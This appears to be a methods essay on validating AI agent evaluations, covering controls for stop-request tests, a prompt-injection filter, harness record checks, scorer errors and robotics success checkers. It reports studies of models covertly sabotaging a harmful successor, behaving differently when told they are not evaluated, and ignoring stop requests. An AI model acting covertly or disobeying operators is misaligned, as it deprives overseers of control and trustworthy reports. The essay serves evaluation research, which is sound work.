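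A scorer that marks every run as disobedient would pass the last control. To rule this out, testers need a case that looks like the trigger but calls for no change in behaviour. In the stop-request test, the harness could send "The folder looks good so far" after ninety seconds. An agent that keeps editing has done nothing wrong, so a scorer that flags it is responding to the arrival of a message rather than its content. The scheming project's scorer, which logged covert violations on the model's first turn, would have failed this kind of control.

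The harmless message also helps distinguish an agent that understands a stop request from one that halts whenever it receives any message. Their records on stop requests look the same, but the second agent will also abandon its work when someone praises it.

A detector that works by a threshold has to be tested on harmless cases that were not used to set the threshold. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a filter for search systems that pass web pages to a language model. The filter withholds pages that may contain hidden instructions. They set its threshold on one collection of data so that it would withhold at most 0.5% of clean pages, and it withheld 0.498%. This figure was bound to be within the limit because they had chosen the threshold to meet it. On new queries, the same threshold withheld between 0.59% and 0.65%, depending on the search method. The difference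 is small and could be partly chance, which is hard to judge because the paper does not report how many clean pages the first figure is based on.

### A file tool that reads nothing

*Doc2Harness*, the October 2026 benchmark in which models write agent software, includes several of these controls in its scoring. A script replaces the model that would normally use the software, and the scorer observes the software's model requests, the files on disk, the exit code and the command output.

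In the benchmark's test of blocked access, the script asks the read tool to open a link to a forbidden file. A tool that can't read anything passes this test, because the file's contents never appear in the next request to the model. Assuming the assertion itself is correct, Ge and colleagues identify three causes of a vacuous pass and have a control for each.

The tool's results may never reach the channel under observation. If the software reads files properly but never puts their contents into a request, forbidden contents will be missing along with all other file contents. The "channel" control has the read tool open a permitted file and checks that its contents appear in a request.

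The access might have failed even without a rule forbidding it, because the link is broken or the outside file doesn't exist. The "same form" control opens the same link through the software's command line, where the rule doesn't apply. If the command line can't read the file either, the read tool's failure is not evidence that the rule blocked it.

The software may refuse everything of this type for a reason unrelated to the rule. For example, a read tool might reject this link because it rejects all links, including the harmless ones people use every day. The "reverse" control replaces the link with one that points to a file inside the permitted area and checks that the tool reads it. This is a harmless case in the sense described above. It also serves as the channel control, because receiving the file's contents shows that the channel works, so the blocked-access test needs only the other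 two controls.

Each control uses the same files and starting state as the test it supports, and changes only the input or the route of access. Of the 328 test cases, 130 have at least one control. If a control fails, Ge and colleagues record every test case that depends on it as a failure, even those that passed. This is reasonable here because the model under evaluation wrote the read tool. In a safety evaluation, where the testers usually provide the tools, a failed control should make the result undetermined.

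The rule can also be too strict. If the read tool correctly blocks the link but the command line is broken, the same-form control fails and the correct block counts as a failure. This is probably acceptable in a benchmark that requires both tools to work.

We don't know how much the controls changed the scores, because Ge and colleagues report pass rates only with the controls in force. Under those conditions, the best of nineteen models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.05% of the test cases and the weakest passed 27.44%. Ge and colleagues don't count the passes that a control overturned, or compare the ranking with the one the tests would have produced without controls. The case for the controls therefore rests on the persuasive logic of examples like the read tool, rather than on a measured benefit.

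### Comparison runs that show no effect

To show that a defence works, an evaluator needs to know how often the harm occurs without it. The undefended runs are the positive control. If the harm does not appear in them, the test cannot show that the defence prevented anything.

*SearchInject* had this problem with one of its two measurements, but not with the main one. The main measurement was exposure, which is whether a page with a planted instruction got into the ten pages that the language model received. With one common search method, this happened in 94% of cases without the filter and 16% with it. The relative reduction was between 83% and 84% for all three search methods. The high rate without the filter shows that this measurement could detect a benefit.

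In a follow-up experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured whether the language model carried out the planted instruction, which they call a hijack. They chose 104 cases in which the page reached the model without the filter. They tested two small models, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned it not to trust retrieved pages. The filter removed the planted instruction in 83 of the 104 cases. The hijacking results were the same for all four combinations of model and prompt.

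| Condition | Cases | Confirmed hijacks | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 104 | 0 | 4 |
| With the filter | 104 | 0 | 4 |

The first row shows no hijacks without the filter, so the absence of hijacks in the second row isn't evidence that the filter worked. Counting every unresolved case as a hijack doesn't change this, since both rows would then have four. Zhou and colleagues therefore rightly decline to estimate any reduction in successful attacks. The results don't show that the filter has no benefit either, because a test that records no hijacks in any condition can't show whether the filter helps.

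Several things could explain the missing hijacks. The models may have been too weak to follow the planted instructions, since on clean pages they chose the correct label from three options only 38% to 52% of the time. Each page was cut to 450 characters and each answer to 128 tokens, which left little room for a second task. The scoring also did not go as planned, because two human reviewers were unavailable and Zhou and colleagues finalised the automatic checks only after seeing preliminary labels. Five answers first counted as hijacks did not contain the text transformation the planted instruction asked for. A few scripted answers that did carry out the instruction would have shown whether the scorer could recognise a hijack. If it could, the models would have been the more likely explanation.

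### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

The hijacking measurement lacked what medical researchers call assay sensitivity. The term appears in EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, the European edition of an international guideline on what to compare a new treatment with. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, quotes the definition: "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment".

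The problem is most serious in a non-inferiority trial, which is meant to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. EFSPI explains that such a trial can be indirect evidence that the new drug works, provided earlier trials showed that the established drug was better than a placebo. Suppose researchers compare a new painkiller with an old one in people whose headaches would have gone within an hour anyway. After two hours both groups are free of pain and the drugs look equally good, but a placebo would have given the same result.

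When a trial finds one treatment better than another, the result shows that the trial was sensitive enough to detect a difference of that size. When a trial finds no difference, researchers need other evidence of its sensitivity, which they can get by adding a placebo group. If more patients still have headaches after two hours on the placebo than on either of two drugs, the trial can detect a drug effect, and equal results for the two drugs are evidence that they work about equally well. Where a placebo would be unethical, researchers have to argue for the trial's sensitivity on other grounds. The edition of the guideline from the FDA, the American drug regulator, discusses two: historical evidence that trials of this kind detect drug effects, and appropriate conduct of the present trial.

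The same reasoning applies when a laboratory reports that a new model is "no worse than its predecessor" on a safety test. If the test recorded no violations by either model, the comparison is like a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group. AI testers have much less reason than doctors to rely on historical evidence, because they can write an agent that is certain to disobey, while a doctor can't produce a patient who is certain to respond to treatment.

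### Routes that a control does not take

A control shows only that the test works under the conditions of the control run. In the stop-request test, suppose the testers write their disobedient script to spend four minutes on the folder, like the slow agent. The message arrives after ninety seconds, the script ignores it, and the scorer marks all hundred runs as disobedient. The control succeeds, but the test is still useless for the fast agent, which finishes before the message is due. A disobedient script that takes one minute would have exposed the fault.

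Testers can vary a script's speed, but a model may depart from the script in ways they have not thought of. A script that edits files with the standard tool shows that the harness logs those edits, but not whether it logs edits by a background process. The blocked-access test has similar gaps. If the harmless link gave a relative path and the forbidden link a full path, a read tool that crashed on full paths would pass the test and both of its controls, even though it had no access rule.

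More controls can close known gaps, and their designers should vary whatever differs most among the agents they plan to test. For gaps nobody foresaw, testers have to check each of the model's own runs to establish whether the message was sent, when it arrived and how many documents were left.

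## Comparing what the model received with what happened in the environment

In a control run, the testers know what the records should contain because they wrote the script that produced them. They don't know this for a model's own run, and a single log rarely shows what happened. Suppose the harness's log shows that it sent the stop message after ninety seconds, but the folder shows edits until nearly the fourth minute. The agent may have ignored the message, or its software may never have passed the message on. Testers can usually tell which happened if they keep several records of each run and combine them. They can then decide whether the run was a fair test before they score it.

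### Four records of one run

- *Ground-truth events* are changes in the environment. Testers establish them from the environment's own state or log, never from the model's account. In the stop-request test they include the moment at which each document changed on disk.
- *Served content* is whatever the environment sent out, such as a web page, a tool result or the stop message.
- *Recorded input* is what the harness logged as delivered to the model.
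- *Actions* are the model's messages and tool calls.

These records agree when a run goes well, but if only one is kept, anything inferred about the others can be wrong.

A success message, for a start, does not establish that anything changed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a write command in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks on medical records. The agent receives a message that the command executed, but no record changes, and the grader scores the message instead of the record. Three earlier schemes for auditing benchmarks list 27 categories of fault between them, and none of the categories covers this one. (Auditors who use those schemes might still notice it, which a list of categories can't settle.)

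An event can also occur without the environment sending out any sign of it. In an insurance experiment that Kadu and colleagues ran in EnvOS, a policy record changed during 46 of the runs. In 15 of those, the application never sent out the policy page again after the change. The database row, its history and the event log all recorded the change, but an auditor who relied on that page would have found no trace of it.

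Even when the environment serves a page, the model may receive its text without seeing its screenshot. In the same experiment, the harness saved a screenshot at every step and told the model to open it. Claude Opus 5 did so on all 357 steps, but the harness could confirm this for only 217 of Claude Sonnet 5's 297 steps. Sonnet still received the text of each page because the harness put it directly in the prompt.

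Logs can confirm that the model received a message, but they don't record whether it understood. The nearest evidence of comprehension is a change in behaviour that the message explains and that doesn't happen without it, such as an agent that stops after a stop request but carries on after a message of praise. An agent that receives a stop request and misreads it has still failed, because the operator wanted it to stop. Testers therefore need evidence of comprehension mainly if they want to call the failure defiance.

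### From the records to a verdict

The procedure has six steps.

1. Before the first run, write down which events must occur and in what order.
2. Record each kind of event at the place where it happens, with the run's identifier and a sequence number.
3. Join the records by run.
4. Put the joined events in order and compare them with the required order.
5. Classify the run as valid, invalid or undecidable.
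6. Score the valid runs.

In the stop-request test, the harness must first send the message. The message must then enter the model's input, and after that the model must get at least one turn while some documents are still untouched.

Joining records by run fails if one run can affect another. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) calls for separation, meaning that each run starts from a verified fresh state and no other run can change its relevant conditions or outcome. If two agents shared a folder, testers could mistake one agent's edits for disobedience by the other. The paper also considers whether later events can change an outcome after scoring. An agent in the stop-request test might have started a background script that keeps editing after the scorer has read the folder, so testers have to wait for such scripts to finish or prevent them from writing.

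Timestamps from different machines are a poor guide to the order of events, since two clocks can easily disagree by a second or two. Sequence numbers from a single source are safer. Kadu and colleagues tested a simple checker that sorted events by timestamp, and it accepted a doctored record in which the agent approved a claim before the policy changed. Their full pipeline, which followed the database's history, rejected that record.

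The table shows three invented runs, with times in minutes and seconds from the start.

| Event | Record | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last document saved before the request | Ground truth | No. 15 at 1:26 | No. 40 at 1:27 | No. 15 at 1:26 |
| Harness sends the stop message | Served | 1:30 | 1:30 | 1:30 |
| Message enters the model's input | Recorded input | 1:33 | 1:33 | Never |
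| Documents saved after the request | Ground truth | No. 16 at 1:32 | None | Nos. 16–40, from 1:32 to 3:56 |
| Model's closing message | Action | "Stopped", 1:36 | "Stopped", 1:36 | "All done", 3:58 |
| Classification | | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Score | | Obeyed | None | None |

Run A is valid because the message reached the model while 24 documents were left. The model edited nothing after that, so it obeyed. Document 16 changed two seconds after the harness sent the message but one second before the model received it, so the model could not yet have acted on it.

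In run B, the agent saved its last document three seconds before the harness sent the message. The model received the message and replied that it had stopped, so the transcript appears to show good conduct, but the agent had no work left to stop.

The recorded input for run C shows that the request never reached the model, because the agent's software was holding it in a queue. Judged only by the 25 documents saved after the request, the run would look like flagrant disobedience.

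A scorer that used only the time of sending would have got all three cases wrong, marking A and C as disobedient and B as obedient.

Testers sometimes can't tell whether a run was valid. Suppose the agent's software crashes in run C and loses its input log for the second minute, and the folder shows sixteen finished documents and no later edits. The agent may have received the message and obeyed it, or the crash may have ended the run before the message arrived. Testers should report such a run as undecidable, because calling it invalid would imply that they know the message never arrived.

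### Why the score comes last

Testers who look at the score first will probably examine only the runs that surprised them, which in a test of misconduct are the failures. They then discard the failures that turn out to be invalid and keep every vacuous pass, so their corrections only make the model look better.

Kadu and colleagues ran their early experiments in this order. Their software checked for success before it checked delivery, so it never examined whether a successful run was valid. When they went back over 53 successes, 9 would have failed at least one version of the delivery check. Later corrections to that check left the verdicts unchanged, and Kadu and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a defence of the old procedure. In the later experiments they fixed the validity rules before the first model run and allowed only a limited number of replacements, so nobody could keep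 rerunning a case until it came out well. (The rules still differed between tasks, since a run in which the change never fired counted as a failure in one and led to a replacement in the other.)

Deciding what counts as delivery is harder when the agent has to act to receive the information. In an early clinic experiment, a run was originally valid only if the model received a screenshot of the review page. Sonnet 5 succeeded in six of ten runs and had opened the screenshot in all six. In three of the four failures, it received the information as text but did not open the screenshot. The original rule would have excluded those three failures, giving a result of 6 of 7. The reported result was 6 of 10, under a looser rule adopted after the outcomes were known.

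Sonnet chose to open the screenshot, and a rule that excludes runs because of the agent's choices can remove exactly the failures the test is meant to find. It seems better to base the rule on whether the harness delivered the information, and to treat what the agent does next as its conduct. In the stop-request test, a message stuck in a queue is a harness failure, but if the message reaches the agent's inbox and the agent has instructions to read its inbox, leaving it unopened is the agent's failure.

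### A value that changes after the agent has read it

EnvOS applies this procedure to values that go stale during a run. Kadu and colleagues call each such change a perturbation and define it by four parts:

ρ = (δ, τ, c, g)

Here δ is the change to the application's stored data, and the trigger τ is the condition that causes it. The disclosure channel c determines what the agent can see of the change afterwards, and the guard g ensures the change happens only once.

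When an agent takes an action, the application normally moves from its current state to a new one. If the trigger condition holds and the guard shows that the change has not yet fired, EnvOS applies δ on top of that move. Keeping δ and c separate lets the testers vary what the agent learns without altering the underlying change.

In the clinic task, the agent books a patient into an appointment after looking through mail, a calendar and a booking portal. A page in the portal lists where each session takes place. Once the portal has served that page, the agent's next request to the booking form moves the session to another clinic without any announcement. The agent can reopen the page at any time and find the new location.

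The agent has to receive the old value before the change, because otherwise it has no stale information to correct. If the session moved before the agent opened the page, the agent would read the new location, book it and appear to have handled a change it never faced. An earlier version of EnvOS had a fault of this kind. The change fired only if the agent revisited a page, which it did not do in 3 of 12 runs. A success in one of those runs would have looked like evidence of recovery.

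The insurance task adds some arithmetic. The agent approves a claim for the smaller of two amounts:

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

The limit changes after the agent has seen the policy page and opened the approval form. In one case, it rises from 1,550 to 3,050. The patient claims 2,769.51 with a deductible of 75, so the right amount to approve is 2,694.51. An agent that uses the old limit approves 1,550, and an agent that copies the new limit without calculating approves 3,050.

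Kadu and colleagues later reconstructed the 48 counted runs by Opus and Sonnet from the raw logs. Two were controls in which nothing changed. In the other 46, the change came a median of 19.9 seconds after the application last served the old limit, and the agent approved the claim a median of 75.6 seconds after the change. The shortest gap between change and approval was 22.4 seconds. In each of these 46 runs, the old limit was therefore out of date when the agent acted, and the agent had some time to look again.

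### Checks before any model runs

Before EnvOS admits a task, it runs scripts through it and checks five things:

- The change fires at the right moment, once, and alters nothing else.
- The pages that the agent can see agree with the stored data.
- At least one script can complete the task.
- A script with the weakness under test fails where a careful script succeeds.
- The scorer rejects corrupted records and accepts good ones.

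Each check returns PASS, VIOLATION or MONITOR ERROR. A monitor error means that EnvOS could not carry out the check, and it blocks the task as a violation does. The repaired release gate gained the same third verdict, which EnvOS applies before the evaluation starts. In one trial of the scorer, curly brackets in the data broke a text template, so the test software failed to build a valid record that the scorer should have accepted. EnvOS returned a monitor error, and Kadu and colleagues counted the case as a miss and did not rerun it.

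The scripts exposed a serious flaw in the design of an early clinic task. The careful script reread the sessions page just before opening the booking form, but opening the form made the session move, so the script always acted on the old location. If the task had gone ahead unchanged, the testers would have used that script as proof that a careful agent could succeed. They rewrote the script to reread the page after opening the form, and it then succeeded every time. They kept the earlier version as an example of a script that should fail.

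Scripted tests can find only the faults that the scripts trigger. Kadu and colleagues list eleven defects found during development, and for seven of them the software had already given a verdict on a model's run. In one case, the provider reported that the session had reached its usage limit, and the software scored this as a mistake by the model. In another, the classifier looked for proof of delivery in runs that had no notice to deliver, and would have thrown out 25 genuine failures as invalid. Another defect appeared only when a model dismissed a notice from a page where no script had dismissed one.

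### What the agents did

In the clinic task, Opus 5 was given each of sixteen cases under three conditions. The final review page showed either nothing extra, a reminder to check the session with a link to the original page, or the same reminder and link plus the current location. The insurance task had two conditions, with and without the current policy on the review page. The stored value changed in all of these runs.

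| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

The clearest result is that showing Opus the new location helped it far more than reminding it to check. In thirteen of the sixteen cases, Opus succeeded when shown the location but failed with the reminder, and the reverse never happened. With the reminder, it followed the link in only one of sixteen runs. If the two displays were equally useful, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 4,000 experiments (p = 0.000244). The result remains significant after correction for all twelve tests in the paper (p = 0.00293).

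It is reasonable to read the score of 0 out of 16 as a finding about Opus in this interface rather than the result of a broken test. A second program checked the validity of each run from the raw logs, and its results matched the original verdict on all 53 attempts, 51 of which were valid. The 15 successes also show that Opus could complete the booking within its limit of 48 actions, at least when it did not have to go back for the location.

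It would be less reasonable to say that Opus ignored the change, because nobody had told it that anything had changed. The experiment cannot show how much harm the change did, because the main comparisons had no matching condition in which the session did not move. Showing the location also meant Opus did not have to return to the sessions page, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of skipping that step from the effect of seeing two conflicting locations.

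Opus did much better in the insurance task than in the clinic task, where it scored zero. Without the extra display, it went back to the policy record after the change in all ten insurance runs, while Sonnet did so in one. But the insurance instructions refer to the limit "as it stands when you approve", which may well have encouraged Opus to check, and the clinic instructions contained no such hint. The two scores therefore can't be combined into a single measure of how reliably Opus checks for changes.

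Sonnet's improvement from 1 to 9 is significant on its own (p = 0.0078) but not after correction for twelve tests (p = 0.078). Kadu and colleagues chose that correction only after they had the insurance results, and they report both figures. A script that copied the displayed limit would also have improved, from 0 to 7 out of 10, so in most cases a correct answer did not show whether an agent had done the calculation. It did in three cases, where the new limit was higher than the amount due, and Sonnet got all three right.

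In all five of its failures with the policy on display, Gemini used up its forty actions without approving anything. These failures may reflect slow navigation more than stale information. Gemini also received its screenshots by a different route from the Claude models, and each model had only one run per case and condition, so the table does not support ranking the models.

### Deliberately corrupted records

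The validity checks need testing as well. Kadu and colleagues did this with a form of mutation testing, altering saved records of real runs, for instance so that the change appeared to come before the agent had seen the old value. If someone used these tasks to train agents, each corrupted run that passed the checks could earn a wrong reward.

For one set, a GPT-6 chat designed the cases from only the rules and a description of the files, and Kadu and colleagues then built the records to its specification. For the external set, an agent running Gemini designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them, and the team ran that program without reading it. For comparison, the team wrote a short program of simple log checks for each of the two tasks.

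| | GPT-6's set | External set |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records | 26 | 39 |
| Caught by EnvOS | 24 | 25 |
| Accepted as clean | 0 | 12 |
| No verdict | 2 | 2 |
| Good records rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Caught by simple log checks | 4 | 4 |

The zero in the first column is encouraging, but the detection rate is below 100% because EnvOS reached no verdict in two cases, where a file was missing and the evaluator crashed. The set also has only six corrupted clinic records. Thirteen more of the designs required a run in which the agent had succeeded without extra information, but Opus had produced no such runs.

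The external set is the more demanding test, and EnvOS accepted nearly a third of its corrupted records. The Gemini agent supplied 56 expected verdicts, including one for a record that its program then failed to build. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the 56. Some of their objections look fair. For example, one supposedly corrupted record was identical to the original. Without the disputed cases, EnvOS caught 25 of 29 corrupted records, accepted 2 and gave no verdict on 2. Because Kadu and colleagues raised these objections after seeing the scores, they are right to keep the original count as their main result.

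EnvOS had all the evidence it needed to catch the two misses that they don't dispute, but no part of it compared the records. In one, an unrelated appointment's status had changed in the final database rows, but the archive still contained a verdict that nothing else had changed. In the other, one copy of the event log had a different version number from the other copies.

The gap between 25 and 4 probably overstates EnvOS's advantage over simple log checks. Many of the corruptions altered fields that the simple programs never read, such as the reason a run stopped. On a separate set, where the comparison covered only what the simple clinic program was written to check, that program and EnvOS each caught 11 of 12. For insurance, EnvOS caught 10 and the simple program caught 6. A tester with little time could therefore get much of the benefit from about a hundred lines of code that check the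 order of a few events. EnvOS checks more, including delivery and unintended changes.

#### Faults that got through

Other sets, built by either the team or a model with access to all the code, exposed more gaps. In one record, someone had cut the list of steps short, after the change but before the approval. EnvOS accepted the record as a complete and correct run because its completeness checks, like Jeon's script for searching changed files, looked only at what was still on the list.

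In a second record, every policy page served after the change still showed the old limit, so the agent could not have found the new value by checking. The insurance checks did not cover pages served that late. In a third record, the access log contained two approvals of one claim. EnvOS required at least one approval when it should have required exactly one. The simple insurance program caught this case.

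A tool that replayed EnvOS's own evaluation on saved records performed worst, rejecting none of 18 corrupted clinic records. It recalculated whether information had reached the model but reused the archive's saved verdicts for everything else, including whether the run was valid, which made it of little use as a check. Together, the two programs that worked from the raw logs rejected 14 of the 18.

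Kadu and colleagues then wrote another program with the missing insurance checks, and it caught all 15 corruptions in a new set. The team had designed that set with the known faults in mind, so the perfect score shows that the program performs those checks but gives little evidence that it would catch faults nobody has thought of yet.

### What the records leave open

The programs that check each other in EnvOS share no evaluation code, but one team wrote them all. If that team misunderstood one of its own rules, every program could give the same wrong answer. For one of the checkers, Kadu and colleagues list 14 points where they had to interpret the wording of the rules. They settled two of these after looking at the data, and a stricter reading of one would have made 14 more of Sonnet's early runs invalid.

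The programs also read the same archive. They can detect when two copies of a fact disagree if someone has programmed them to compare the copies. If the harness had written the same wrong time into every copy, none of the programs would have detected the error. Only a record from outside the harness, such as a log kept by a separate machine that relays the traffic, could expose it.

The experiments cover only two tasks on one set of simulated workplace services. EnvOS can keep such complete records because it controls the database, the pages and the timing of the change. Anyone testing an agent on live websites controls none of these and would often have to mark runs as undecidable.

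The most awkward gap in the records is the final input to the model. Kadu and colleagues saved the prompts they sent, but the Claude models ran inside a command-line program that added its own system prompt and tool definitions, and they have no copy of those additions. In the insurance runs, Sonnet also made 338 calls to tools other than the one for reading files. The archive contains the names of those tools but not their responses, so nobody can tell whether the calls were refused or carried out. "Delivered" in these experiments means that the harness handed the information over and, for a screenshot, that the model opened the file. Anyone who runs the stop-request test through a vendor's agent software faces the same limit, because that software may shorten or rearrange the conversation before the model receives it. Testers can log the stop message as it enters the software, but they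 have to infer what the model received unless the vendor supplies the final input.

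## Comparing the scorer's verdict with what the model did

A run can be valid and still get the wrong verdict. This happens when the model receives the trigger and responds, but the scorer measures something that has little to do with that response. The project on scheming found two such errors in its own detectors, a false positive and a false negative.

### A violation before the model wrote anything

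The researchers tested whether models behave worse when they think they are not being evaluated. In each run, they gave a model a memo saying it was either in an evaluation or in production, then a task and up to 20 turns at a command line. To calculate the score, they subtracted the misconduct rate under evaluation from the rate in production. OpenAI's o1, with a goal about its own survival, scored +0.40, by far the strongest signal in the project.

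The signal came from the scorer, which mistook an empty starting file for a covert violation before the model had written anything. The scorer also marked the whole run as a violation if any single turn looked like one, so the run still counted as a violation even if the model went on to write a complete and honest file. After rescoring removed the false positives, which made up 95% of the affected runs, o1's effect fell to 0.00.

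Subtracting one condition from another should cancel an error that affects both equally. The error didn't cancel here, so the false alarms must have been more common in the production runs. The detector gave a false alarm when a model read the file before writing to it, so o1 may have happened to read first more often in those runs. Subtracting conditions therefore doesn't protect against a faulty scorer if the fault depends on what the model does.

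A colleague on the project found a similar fault in a scenario about ranking emails. The scorer counted any change of order as covert, even if the model made it openly, and every model got a scheming rate of 1.00.

### Open responses that counted as nothing

The project's other detector did what its designers intended, which made its error harder to notice. In the original scenario, a model working as a defensive security agent learns of a plan to turn it into an agent that attacks other systems. It has two reasons to react, because its own goal is under threat and the new agent would do harm. The researchers wrote four versions to separate these reasons. In the most informative one, the model keeps its goal but a harmful successor is about to be deployed alongside it, so a model that reacts is not protecting itself.

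The detector looked for covert action, such as secret sabotage of the successor, and reported it in 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs. The researchers then built a classifier that labels each transcript as covert, transparent or none. A transparent response is an open objection, for example a warning in the model's report with a recommendation against deployment. By this measure, Opus responded in all 60 runs, and openly in 88% of them.

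| Model | Runs | Covert action (detector) | Any response (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% |

The detector correctly found that Opus acted covertly in about 12% of runs. The mistake was to read that figure as the share of runs in which Opus reacted to the plan at all. The detector scores an open objection the same as no reaction, and running it on more transcripts wouldn't change that. The size of the error also varies by model, from zero for Gemini, which responded covertly, to 79 percentage points for Minimax, which responded almost entirely openly. The researchers had taken Minimax's low detector rates to mean it was inactive and were about to drop it from the study.

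The paper calls Opus the most principled model in the set. This is debatable, because Opus acted covertly in about seven runs, while Minimax responded less often but almost never in secret. The detector's 12% is the more relevant number for someone who wants to know how often a model sabotages other systems.

### How far to trust the replacement classifier

The researchers revised the classifier's instructions three times against one set of transcripts. They then tested it on 35 others, which a person had labelled by hand and which had played no part in the revisions. The classifier's response labels matched the person's on all 35. The researchers report this as a Cohen's κ of 1.00, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

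κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The set contained 15 covert responses, 9 transparent ones and 11 transcripts with no response. Two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree on about 35% of transcripts, so chance can't explain a perfect match.

Still, the test used only 35 transcripts, and only 11 of them contained no response. The classifier could therefore be wrongly reporting a response in as many as 24% of such runs (the 95% limit). Even an error rate that high would not justify the detector's results for Opus, because the classifier would still label most inactive runs "none", and it didn't give that label to any of Opus's 60 runs.

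Relying on a single annotator is a more serious weakness. Perfect agreement shows that the classifier reproduces one person's judgement, but another reader might not count a mild caveat at the end of a report as an objection. The neutral version of the scenario, which has no threat or harm, gives some reassurance that the classifier does not flag objections indiscriminately. In that version, it flagged no more responses than the detector for five of the six models, and five percentage points more for Minimax.

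The researchers say that reading ten transcripts at the start would have exposed both errors. This is very likely true, since 95% of the affected runs were false positives and about nine in ten of Opus's runs contained an open objection.

### Success checkers in simulated robotics

A scorer that reads the environment's state can also read the wrong part of it. In simulated robotics, the scorer is usually a success checker, a hand-written rule that tests object positions and other quantities at each step. The benchmark ends the run and records a success the first time the rule's conditions hold. Designers often validate a checker by running a reference solution, called a scripted expert, but this shows only that one way of doing the task passes.

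*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. A phantom success occurs when a checker passes a run that did not fulfil the instruction, and a silent failure occurs when it fails a run that did. The paper's tool, SimAudit, has four stages.

1. A language model writes down what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, using only the code.
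2. It proposes up to four situations in which the two descriptions disagree, and predicts the checker's verdict in each.
3. It writes a program that creates the situation in the simulator, with the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the unmodified checker on it.
4. A different model looks at pictures of the scene from several angles and judges whether the robot has done the task. It never sees the code, so the checker's logic can't influence its judgement.

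One task is to place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the robot has commanded its grippers to open. It does not test the object's height. SimAudit had the robot hold a computer mouse above the stand and command the grippers to open, and the checker reported success while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm up.

The model proposed 568 situations, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. About two thirds of those failed the visual review, often because they could arise only if the program moved an object through the air by itself. Song and colleagues then removed duplicates, which left 61 defects.

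| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom successes | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| Silent failures | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | 49 |

The benchmarks err in different directions because their checkers have different faults. Many RoboCasa365 checkers are too lenient, and one counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it. RoboDojo checkers tend to add requirements, and one rejects a figure 8 because the robot has turned it upside down. Many RoboTwin checkers read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, so they pass some failed attempts and fail some successful ones. For example, a robot can place a cup correctly on its coaster and still fail because it sent an opening command of 0.7 and the checker requires more than 0.8.

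Two people examined and confirmed all 61 defects. They also examined 50 of the rejected situations and found no real defects. The 61 are therefore probably genuine, but the audit can't measure how many defects the model did not propose.

#### Runs that ended too early to judge

In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker reported success while the robot was still holding the object. Song and colleagues let those ten runs continue with the gripper opening, and each time the object ended up in the right place. The checker's verdict would therefore have been only slightly early if the robot was about to let go, but if the robot would have frozen at that point, the checker passed an unfinished task. Rescoring the saved records can't show which happened, because the checker ended each run before the robot could let go or fail to.

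#### Repairing the checkers

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers in three ways. They replaced indirect signals with physical measurements, such as whether the fingers still press on the object. They added conditions the instruction required and removed those it did not mention. They also required success to last for one second, because one checker had passed a stack of three blocks that was falling 60 milliseconds later.

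The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 runs by scripted experts, so the tasks can still be completed under the new conditions. The team also tested the checkers on the situations that had exposed the 61 defects, but those situations cover only known faults.

They then ran publicly released robot-control models and scored the same runs with both versions of the checkers. On RoboTwin, all five models' scores fell by between 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points. On RoboCasa365, four models' scores fell by between 1.5 and 3.8 points and two stayed the same. On RoboDojo, all six models' scores rose by between 0.9 and 9.1 points. The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 of its tasks, but the others cover only tasks with a known defect, so the effect on a full RoboCasa365 or RoboDojo score would probably be smaller.

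Some single tasks had much larger errors than these averages. In one, the robot has to press a bell, and the simulator sometimes reported contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. The repair reduced the success rate of one model, X-VLA, from 95% to 20% and that of another, π0.5, to zero. A third, LingBot-VA, lost none of its successes.

The repair did not change the order of the models on any of the three benchmarks, but on RoboDojo, where each model had only 110 runs, it cut the leader's margin from six successes to one.

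### Faults in the audit itself

The code that audits a test can fail in the same ways as the test. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran on two small open models with 200 items per benchmark.

Their method was to edit the test items and see whether the scores changed only when they should. Relabelling the options or rephrasing a question should make little difference. An edit that reverses the point of the question should usually change the answer. They summarised the outcome as a ratio:

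ratio = change from edits to the point / max(change from format edits, change from rephrasing, 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds to content and ignores presentation, but it can also occur because the format edits never reached the model and so changed nothing. A broken audit can therefore make a benchmark look better.

The first of the researchers' five failure modes is an edit that has no effect on what the scorer uses. Their code for relabelling the answer options stored the new style in a field that the prompt-building code did not read. After they fixed that code, only 0.2% of format edits on the TruthfulQA benchmark and 1.8% on BBQ left the prompts it built unchanged. But the scorer built its own prompts in a separate file, which they had not fixed, and 100% of the edits on both benchmarks had no effect on those prompts.

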